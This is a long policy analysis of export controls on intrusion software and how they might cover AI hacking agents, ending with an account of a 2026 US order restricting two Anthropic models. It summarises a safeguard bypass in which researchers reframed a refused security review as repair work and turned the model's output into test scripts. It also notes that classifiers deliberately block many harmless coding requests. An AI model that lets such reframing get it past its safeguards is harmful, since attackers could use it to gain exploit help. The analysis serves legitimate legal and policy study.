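4. What does the exporter know? ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the program to affect information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator".

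A security consultancy or police force in Germany could therefore receive the program, as could a private hospital in China. A Chinese software company could receive it to analyse a flaw in its own product, but BIS says a general wish to improve a customer's security isn't enough. None of them could receive it under ACE if the seller knew they meant to break into a competitor's systems. A company that fails one of the steps can look for another exception or apply for a licence.

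The broad definition of a government user includes individuals working on a government's behalf, as well as utilities, airports and railways in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. BIS gives the example of an American who trains the security staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. ACE covers the training, but the trainer may need a licence if the partner invites a few government officials and their technical consultants.

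ACE also applies to deemed exports. When a company in the United States shows controlled source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country. ACE's limits on private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries don't apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer in California can usually work on the code unless she is acting for the Chinese government or her employer has reason to expect misuse.

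Only the last of the four steps depends on whether the tool's eventual target has agreed to be attacked, which separates a penetration test from a crime. It is also the hardest step to apply. It depends on what the exporter knows at the time of export, so a seller who first learns of an abuse a year later has not broken the condition. Several commenters on the 2021 interim rule asked BIS to explain when an exporter would have "reason to know" of misuse. BIS referred them to its general know-your-customer guidance and declined to write guidance specific to this field.

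### European and British law

The EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, applies directly in every member state, although national authorities decide on licences. It includes the Wassenaar entries, and its Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A government can require a licence for these items, and an exporter that discovers a risk of such a use must tell the government.

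The catch-all is narrower than it sounds, because the regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as one specially designed for the covert surveillance of "natural persons". A program that looks for flaws in a company's servers would be hard to fit into that definition, even if somebody later used it for repression. The article has had little visible effect so far. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), another SIPRI study, found no reports of a government or a company using the notification procedure. By October 2024, five member states had used a related power to require licences whenever an exporter has grounds to suspect misuse.

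Transfers within the EU are another gap. The regulation requires licences to move certain very sensitive items between member states, but not those in the spyware entries. A company in one member state can therefore supply a government in another with less scrutiny than it would face selling outside the EU.

British law has diverged slightly from EU law since Brexit. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) still draws on EU regulation 428/2009, which Britain has kept as domestic law, while the 2021 version applies in Northern Ireland. Exporters in Great Britain are therefore subject to the Wassenaar entries but not to Article 5 of the 2021 regulation.

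Britain has a different catch-all. In 2022 it extended its controls on unlisted items for military use to include items for police forces, security services and intelligence organisations in embargoed destinations, and it added China to those destinations. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used these powers to control exports of surveillance technology. The British catch-all depends mainly on who will receive the item, so officials don't have to show that its designers meant it for spying on people. This makes it easier to apply to a general hacking tool, but only if the recipient is in an embargoed destination.

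### The Pall Mall Process

New agreements have become difficult to reach in Wassenaar because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. France and the UK launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024, partly to address what existing rules miss. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners use it to discuss commercial hacking capabilities, and in April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states. By March 2026, 27 states had endorsed the code, including the United States, Japan, Ghana and most of the EU.

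The code is voluntary. Its supporters agree to consider the risk of repression and human rights abuses when deciding on licences, and to limit exports to a specific user with a lawful and legitimate purpose. They also promise to explore better coverage in their export rules and to publish clearer guidance for exporters. Officials involved have said the code focuses on spyware, hackers-for-hire, and flaws and exploits. That covers more than the Wassenaar entries do, at least as BIS reads them.

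How much the process can add depends on which governments join. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 companies making spyware, including 11 in Israel, nine in Italy and five in India. Italy has endorsed the code, but Israel and India are not listed as supporters. The code still gives governments a common starting point for changing their own laws, which they can do without Russia's agreement.

### What the controls have achieved

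Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results" against the spread of spyware. The controls gave governments an agreed technical description of the tools, a record of who was selling them and the legal power to stop a sale. The EU licensing data that Bromley and Maletta compiled is the clearest evidence that governments use this power.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
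|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for intrusion-software tools | 7 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 20 (applications) |
| Refusals for all surveillance tools | no data | 17 | 34 | no data | 81 | 32 | 35 | 37 |

Refusals are broken down by type only for 2017, when governments refused 13 licences for intrusion-software tools and granted 16. If that year was typical, officials were scrutinising applications. But only 14 member states supplied data for 2022, and governments haven't published which products the licences covered, some of which may have been advanced penetration-testing tools. The figures also can't show whether a customer who was turned away in Europe bought something similar elsewhere.

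At least one supplier appears to have moved some of its work to avoid the rules. FinFisher, which makes the FinSpy spyware, reportedly shifted that work to offices in countries outside Wassenaar. Other companies stayed and complied. One European producer of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in being controlled, because it could expect more political and economic support from its government.

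Export approval doesn't guarantee good use, either. Bromley and Maletta cite a press report that the Greek government admitted licensing the company Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Korzak also points out that European export controls can do little about what European governments buy for themselves. In 2021 journalists reported that several EU governments had used the Israeli company NSO Group's Pegasus spyware without triggering export controls, and a European Parliament committee later found that some of this use had broken EU law.

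The measures with the most visible effect restricted exports to companies that sell hacking tools, rather than exports by them. In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group and three other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may send them. It added four companies connected with Intellexa and Cytrox in July 2023. Bromley and Maletta say that US controls and sanctions are widely credited with a significant impact on the companies they targeted. The United States also used financial sanctions, visa bans and limits on its own purchases of spyware, so it is hard to say how much the Entity List achieved alone.

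### What they have cost researchers

The United States withdrew its 2015 draft, so the worst predictions about it were never tested there. Europe offers better evidence, since exporters there worked under the original 2013 wording from the end of 2014. The licensing data show no surge in applications from researchers. That could be because authorities applied the rules sensibly and most research was never affected, or because researchers ignored the rules or quietly stopped sharing their work. Licence counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

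The 2017 changes resolved many of the objections. BIS received 12 comments on its 2021 rule, down from almost 300 on the 2015 draft. The controls also still seem to serve most of their original purpose, because a company that sells spyware to a security ministry isn't reporting a flaw to anyone who will fix it.

One company still complained that the rules on government users would discourage collaboration with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws for a reward), because exporters would have to check each person's government connections before talking to them. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to do so, but thought this necessary to keep tools from hostile governments. Others objected that researchers often share what they know before there is any particular flaw to fix. BIS replied that the controls had never covered most of this sharing, such as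 describing attackers' methods or naming a product that contains a flaw.

BIS estimated the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered a better number. The estimate seems too low to cover much legal advice, and this kind of estimate can't include the exchanges that people abandon because they are unsure of the law.

Companies told Bromley and Brockmann in late 2025 and early 2026 that they still didn't know how the controls applied to some ordinary security work, such as writing an exploit to test a client's defences when the work might never lead to a vulnerability disclosure. Apart from the American FAQs, Britain's 2015 notice was still the only national guidance devoted to the intrusion-software entries. One exploit seller had solved the problem by talking directly to officials at its licensing authority, but that is harder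 for an independent researcher who doesn't know whom to call.

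## Would an AI testing agent fall under those export controls?

The American FAQs of 2022 and the British notice of 2015 predate AI testing agents, so their answers have to be extended to cover such agents. How far they can be extended depends on what the developer releases, because the scaffold, the weights, remote access and the agent's written answers each raise a different legal question.

Suppose an American company builds an agent called Ferret. Its scaffold runs a network scanner, launches exploits and includes a control program that sends commands to whatever Ferret has installed on the target. Its model is general-purpose and can also write essays and fix spreadsheets. The company could release the scaffold's code, release the model's weights, or keep both private and sell access.

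### The scaffold

Ferret's scanner falls outside 4D004, the entry for software that generates, commands or delivers intrusion software. BIS says the entry doesn't cover port scanners, packet sniffers, protocol analysers, or vulnerability scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them. It does cover tools specially designed to launch exploits that meet the definition of intrusion software, and Ferret's exploit launcher and control program appear to be such tools.

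BIS adds that a testing tool would escape control if it wasn't designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools. That would exempt many current agents, which the NCSC found noisy. But BIS's answer is hard to reconcile with the definition of intrusion software, which a program can also meet by defeating a device's protections, even if it is easy to detect. A cautious exporter probably wouldn't rely on that answer.

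The American arms export rules use almost the same definition of "specially designed" as the EAR. Under eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, software qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. One of the definition's exemptions, in the text on FindLaw, covers general-purpose software whose developer had no particular product in mind.

Ferret's exploit launcher meets the test easily, but a simpler scaffold might not. A minimal agent such as Cochise needs little more than a loop that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, and a coding assistant uses much the same loop. The main difference may be a page of instructions telling the model to attack a network. A lawyer could argue that the instructions are part of the software and give it its purpose. Whether the product needed a licence would then depend on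 a text file that customers could write themselves.

The company could also sell only the loop and leave customers to connect a free attack framework such as Metasploit, much as HexStrike AI connects a model to existing tools. The loop would probably count as general-purpose software, and the framework is already public. The entry fits Cobalt Strike better, because its seller ships the attack functions in one package.

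If Ferret's control program encrypts its traffic, the encryption entry (5D002) and License Exception ENC would apply instead, as they do for other testing tools.

Publication removes most of these problems. In a close parallel, BIS says that a commercial tool specially designed to deliver exploits for unlocking, or "jailbreaking", mobile phones would come under 4D004, but that the same tool would be outside the EAR if it were publicly available. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, has separate criteria for published encryption code. If the company gave Ferret's code away, but only to vetted testers who promised not to pass it on, the exemption probably wouldn't apply, because published software has to be free of restrictions on further distribution.

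An unpublished scaffold can remain under American rules after it leaves the United States. If a German company built Ferret's code into its own product, the EAR would generally still apply to that product when controlled American software made up more than 25% of its value. The threshold drops to 10% for exports to embargoed countries and those designated as supporters of terrorism. It isn't obvious how to calculate that share for a scaffold that is worth little without a model.

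### The weights

Export rules could treat weights as software or as "technology", which here means technical information, and Kolja Brockmann examines both options in an analysis for SIPRI. Software that the control lists don't name individually is controlled only if it is specially designed or modified for a controlled item. Technology is generally controlled only if it is "required" to achieve the performance or function that makes an item controlled. Wassenaar's examples of technical data include models, formulae and tables, so Brockmann thinks a trained AI model could conceivably count as technical data.

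Ferret's general model would probably fail both tests. Brockmann argues that basic machine-learning algorithms have too many uses to be "required" for a particular controlled item, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a model that can do many things besides write exploits. BIS's summary of 4E001.c, the entry for technology used to develop intrusion software, doesn't contain the word "required", but Wassenaar defines technology as "specific information necessary" for a product. Nobody can read instructions for building exploits directly from a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The holder has to run the model and ask for the instructions, so the weights seem more like software that can produce technology than technology itself.

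Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on narrower material, could change the answer. Suppose the company trains Ferret's model on thousands of exploits, each labelled by whether it got past antivirus software. 4D004 covers software "modified" to generate intrusion software as well as software designed to do so. Brockmann suggests looking for the developer's intentions at each stage, including how it selected and labelled the training data, and these labels would be strong evidence. The fine-tuned weights would probably fall under 4D004 as modified software.

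Other kinds of fine-tuning are harder to classify:

- Training a model to find flaws would probably leave it outside the entry, since BIS exempts scanners that don't exploit what they find. But a model that gets better at finding flaws may also get better at exploiting them.
- Training a model to stop refusing requests adds no new hacking skill, though it may make the existing skill much easier to use.
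- A large developer might include some hacking exercises in a general training programme. At some point the exercises could amount to designing the model for attack, but no official guidance says where.

The test therefore depends on what the developer meant to build, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. A small model fine-tuned for exploits could be far less capable and still need a licence. Brockmann concedes that controls can't cover every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

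Whether weights are software or technology also matters when they stay in the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that access to weights is probably a release of technology. But weights arguably resemble object code, because computers run them and people can't read them. If the weights were controlled at all, giving a foreign engineer in the company's California office access to them might require a licence if they are technology, but not if they are object code.

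For a time, the American list had an entry just for model weights, 4E091. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added it to control certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the entry came off the list on 19 November 2026.

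The intrusion-software entries stayed in place throughout, as did the controls on particular users and uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that these user and use controls apply to items of American origin even if no entry lists them. The company could therefore send Ferret's unpublished general weights to most foreign customers without a licence, but not for every purpose. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for a specific item, as it did in the Anthropic order of June 2026.

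If the company publishes the weights, the exemption for published software and technology should apply, even to weights it has fine-tuned for attack. The abandoned entry wouldn't have changed this, since it covered only closed-weight models. Controls on unpublished weights are hard to enforce because the weights cross borders as files. Brockmann notes that authorities have to rely on measures such as specialised audits and digital forensics to prove an unlicensed transfer.

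### Access to a hosted agent

If the company keeps Ferret on its own servers in Virginia, customers never receive the scaffold or the weights. BIS said in 2022 that running testing software from an American server is not an export, but its answer concerned a professional who ran the software herself to test her own clients abroad. With a hosted agent, a foreign customer may control the test and may point the agent at somebody else's network.

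BIS has dealt with foreign users in other opinions, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, summarises its long-standing position. A company could let people abroad use commercial software on an American server without exporting it, as long as they couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A foreign customer could probably operate Ferret on the same basis.

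The condition about code and technology is harder to meet with an agent than with most hosted software. An accounting program returns figures, while Ferret might return an exploit, a new tool or an explanation of how to build one. During a test, the model in Virginia might write a program and the scaffold might install it on a machine in Germany. An exploit would need no licence under BIS's reading. A program for commanding other intrusion software could fall under 4D004, and sending it to Germany looks like an export even though Ferret never left Virginia. The tester mentioned software created "on the fly" in the question to BIS, but BIS didn't address such software separately.

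The government could also argue that access to the model is a release of the technology inside it. The best argument for this is that a foreign customer might copy some of Ferret's abilities without seeing its weights. The customer could do this by distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers.

Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch. It notes that BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either. It also compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is laborious but possible, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison works best for foreign nationals inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. But a customer abroad who uses a hosted model doesn't receive its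 object code.

The Commerce Department took a broader view in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, and European governments disagree among themselves about remote use.

If hosted access isn't an export, License Exception ACE doesn't apply, and neither does its condition that the exporter must not know of a planned attack on somebody who hasn't consented. Ferret's provider could still be liable under other laws for helping a criminal. But export law wouldn't require the provider to check whether a customer had permission to test a network, even though it could see the target's address in its logs.

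A new American rule restricts some remote use through controls on advanced chips. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced controls meant to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, added up across linked data centres. The rule also applies if the data centre later changes its customers, even if its owner had no part in the original sale.

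BIS did this by attaching the condition to the chips, which cross a border, so it didn't have to declare remote use an export. The rule covers computing power and not models, so it wouldn't require a licence for somebody in China to use a copy of Ferret running in Virginia. Regulators could write a similar end-use control for weights that a company sends to a foreign data centre. It would be harder to write one for a model that never leaves the United States, because there would be no shipment to attach the condition to.

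### The agent's answers

Ferret's answers might need a licence even if its model doesn't. Suppose a customer asks how to take control of a particular make of router, and Ferret returns a working exploit and two pages explaining how to adapt it to other versions. BIS doesn't control the exploit, but the two pages seem to fall under 4E001.c if nobody has published their contents.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the general case that export controls can cover a model's answers. American export law defines technology by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The article describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count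 as controlled under the arms rules. The institute didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right, and it kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the rules.

Models learn largely from public material, and published information is exempt from the controls, so an answer that repeats a blog post is exempt too. But Just Security argues that a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that an answer to one customer isn't a publication. This seems particularly relevant to testing agents, whose most valuable answers are about flaws that nobody has described before.

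The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure is a better reason to think that most answers in authorised tests need no licence. BIS gives the example of a tester who comes across information for developing intrusion software and passes it to the client, who can then fix the weakness. Ferret could do the same for a company testing its own website. The exclusion wouldn't cover a customer who wanted to break into other people's routers and had no role in fixing them.

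Under BIS's guidance, whether training qualifies for the exclusion can depend on the recipient. Training people to find and repair flaws can qualify. Releasing controlled material to train a foreign organisation to exploit a particular flaw doesn't qualify if the intent is to aid offensive operations. BIS tells trainers to consider who is receiving the training, why, and what they will do with it. A human instructor can ask about this before the course begins, but Ferret's provider may know only the customer's account details and what the customer has typed.

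An article in Just Security argues that the provider would be the exporter, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the provider could still be liable if a customer tricked the model into answering. But classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent. The provider can't reliably make these checks for every answer, and blocking everything that might be controlled would make the agent much less useful. Neither BIS nor the State Department, which administers the arms rules, had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

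ACE would let the provider send answers that count as controlled hacking technology to most private customers outside the restricted countries without applying for a licence. The provider could also keep the model's notes on building the exploit on the server, since a client usually needs to know only where the flaw is, how serious it is and how to fix it.

None of this makes access to the whole model an export. Harvard Law Review discusses a theory raised by law professor Alan Rozenshtein that individual answers might be controlled technology. It objects that answers that don't exist yet provide at most potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release. The theory therefore supports licensing particular answers better than it supports banning use of the model.

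### Likely status under American law

In the table, "inference" marks a conclusion reached by applying the general tests to a case on which BIS has published no specific answer. "EAR99" items are subject to the EAR but not on its control list, and usually need a licence only for certain destinations, users or uses.

| What the company releases | Likely status | Reason | Main doubt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
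| Published scaffold | Outside the EAR | Published software is exempt | Encryption code has separate criteria | BIS guidance on other tools |
| Unpublished scaffold with attack tools | 4D004, or 5D002 if it uses encryption | Specially designed to deliver or command intrusion software | BIS's answer about tools not built to avoid detection | Inference from BIS guidance |
| Unpublished bare scaffold | EAR99 | General-purpose software | Attack instructions might count as part of the design | Inference |
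| Published weights | Outside the EAR | Published software and technology are exempt | BIS has no specific answer on weights fine-tuned for attack | Inference |
| Unpublished general weights | EAR99 | Neither specially designed nor required for hacking | How much hacking practice in training is too much | Inference |
| Unpublished weights fine-tuned for exploits | 4D004 | Modified to generate intrusion software | Proving the developer's purpose | Inference |
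| Hosted agent run by an American tester | No export | The software stays on an American server | Tools that the agent installs abroad | BIS guidance on other tools |
| Hosted agent run by a foreign customer | Probably no export | The customer receives neither scaffold nor weights | Code or technology in the answers; the June 2026 order | Inference from BIS opinions |
| Exploit in an answer | Not a listed hacking tool | BIS doesn't control intrusion software itself | Military exploits may fall under the arms rules | BIS guidance |
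| Unpublished exploit-building instructions in an answer | Possibly 4E001.c | The definition of technology depends on content | Whether the customer is fixing the flaw | Inference, supported by Just Security |

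## What happened when the United States put an export control on two AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

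### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations its strongest models for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block apparent requests for help with hacking. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless.

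Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes another dispute, citing a Washington Post report. After officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, Anthropic told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

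Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week. They found a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, which is a way to get help from a model that its provider meant it to refuse. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

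Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. The formal letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

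The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic shut out Americans as well, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Cobalt Strike's seller screens every order, so it could probably have obeyed a similar letter and kept selling within the United States.

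### Partial relief and return

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks, and on 26 June Lutnick let some users back onto Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the model's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Quartz (2026) reported that the list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable.

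The United States withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses, and to set aside computing power for government testing.

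The company had also worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It concedes that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### What the bypass showed

The most detailed outside account of Amazon's paper is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris. She helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the paper privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review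 the code for security problems. The researchers then presented the job as ordinary repair work and turned the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

Moussouris saw this as the everyday work of defenders, who find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. She argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. But a script that checks a fix often has to attempt the attack, so it may also work against somebody who hasn't made the fix.

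Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. This is fairly strong evidence that the results in the paper were nothing new, but Anthropic was testing its own product and had also chosen Moussouris as a reader. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Moussouris says that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so their signatures are little evidence about its contents.

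Officials described the bypass as much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denies this. We Got This Covered repeats, second-hand, an unnamed White House official's claim that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. Even if that is true, the NSA may have confirmed only that the technique worked. Anthropic accepted that it did but disputed how much anyone gained from it.

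### Recklessness or a misunderstanding?

Sacks said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. One senior official, whom Fox Business didn't name, made the charge of "recklessness". Another official complained that Anthropic had known a bypass could happen and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). That complaint is accurate, since Anthropic had said at the launch that it probably couldn't make any model fully resistant, but the same complaint would apply equally to every other developer.

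A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take the model down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic notified the government several times and nobody objected. Both sides agree that Anthropic kept the model running for some hours after officials asked it to stop.

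Officials may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed source, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the matter in their conversations about the bypass and the controls. Lutnick's letter did mention a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but that fear was about future use rather than the suspected past use.

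In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when he was asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have reached that view after the order, or it could have thought the model was too dangerous despite strong safeguards. But if Anthropic's account is right, the government's case can't have rested on a CAISI finding that the original safeguards were weak.

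### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments before sending one. Kessler said the letters also don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

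Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence purpose.

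The military-intelligence provision is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners. As Harvard Law Review points out, it applies to users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government's best answer is probably that a narrower ban would be easy to evade. A Russian agency could pose as a Canadian company or buy access through a reseller, and Anthropic couldn't verify who its users were. But the agency could also use an American's account, which the letter didn't restrict.

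The other ground has a procedural problem. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies a technology as emerging. In July, Kessler explained why a letter needs less review than a licence application, but that doesn't answer their question.

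Both grounds also require that access to a hosted model count as an export, which is doubtful under BIS's own earlier opinions. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. The House presumably thought existing law didn't cover such access, although legislators sometimes pass bills just to remove doubt.

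Rozenshtein still finds the order more plausible than many critics do. A control on the models' weights would fit export law best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so it would affect only the company's foreign employees. The government could also argue for a control on dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign access on that basis, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block those answers. The legal case therefore depends partly on the disputed facts about the bypass.

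The government's strongest case combines these points. Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export law has always covered intangible software and technology. A model that finds and exploits flaws is plainly dual-use. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) oppose the controls in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, but accept that such a model could give a hostile user real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed. The department could argue that it had no faster way to stop harmful answers than to stop access, but it didn't make that argument in the letter, which named the two models and no particular kind of answer.

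Critics raised constitutional objections too. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

The courts never resolved any of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says Legion's main argument was the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion also said that losing access was making its business less viable. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments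 on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

BIS can therefore try the same thing again. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't take part. This threat means the scheme is not fully voluntary. Rasser proposes replacing the threat with a law that sets graded remedies. Under that law, a narrow bypass might require only a patch and monitoring, while an emergency order would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days.

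### Two theories of control

A government might restrict a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, or it might restrict any model with a dangerous capability. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls these the incremental-risk and capability-based approaches. The argument for the incremental-risk approach is that restricting one of many similar models hurts American companies and allies and denies a determined adversary very little. The argument for the capability-based approach is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. But nearly every advanced model has some capability that officials could call sensitive, so this approach could lead to far more controls.

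If the only evidence is Amazon's paper, the incremental-risk approach favours Anthropic, since people could get the same results from models that stayed on sale. But the paper showed only a sample of what the bypass might do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model behind classifiers. An official could reasonably worry that a technique that worked for a mild request would also work for a dangerous one. Anthropic replies that the technique unblocked only probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, and that no tester had found a bypass that worked broadly. But its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's paper. It would have been better to test the same technique on much harder tasks.

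Officials' explanations mixed the two approaches. One official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass Mythos, which is an argument about incremental risk. The same official said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which is a capability threshold. The two rules cover the same models only while one developer is ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since broken into a better-defended practice network than the one Mythos Preview finished, so a threshold set in June would presumably cover both, even though each new model at that level adds less to what is already available.

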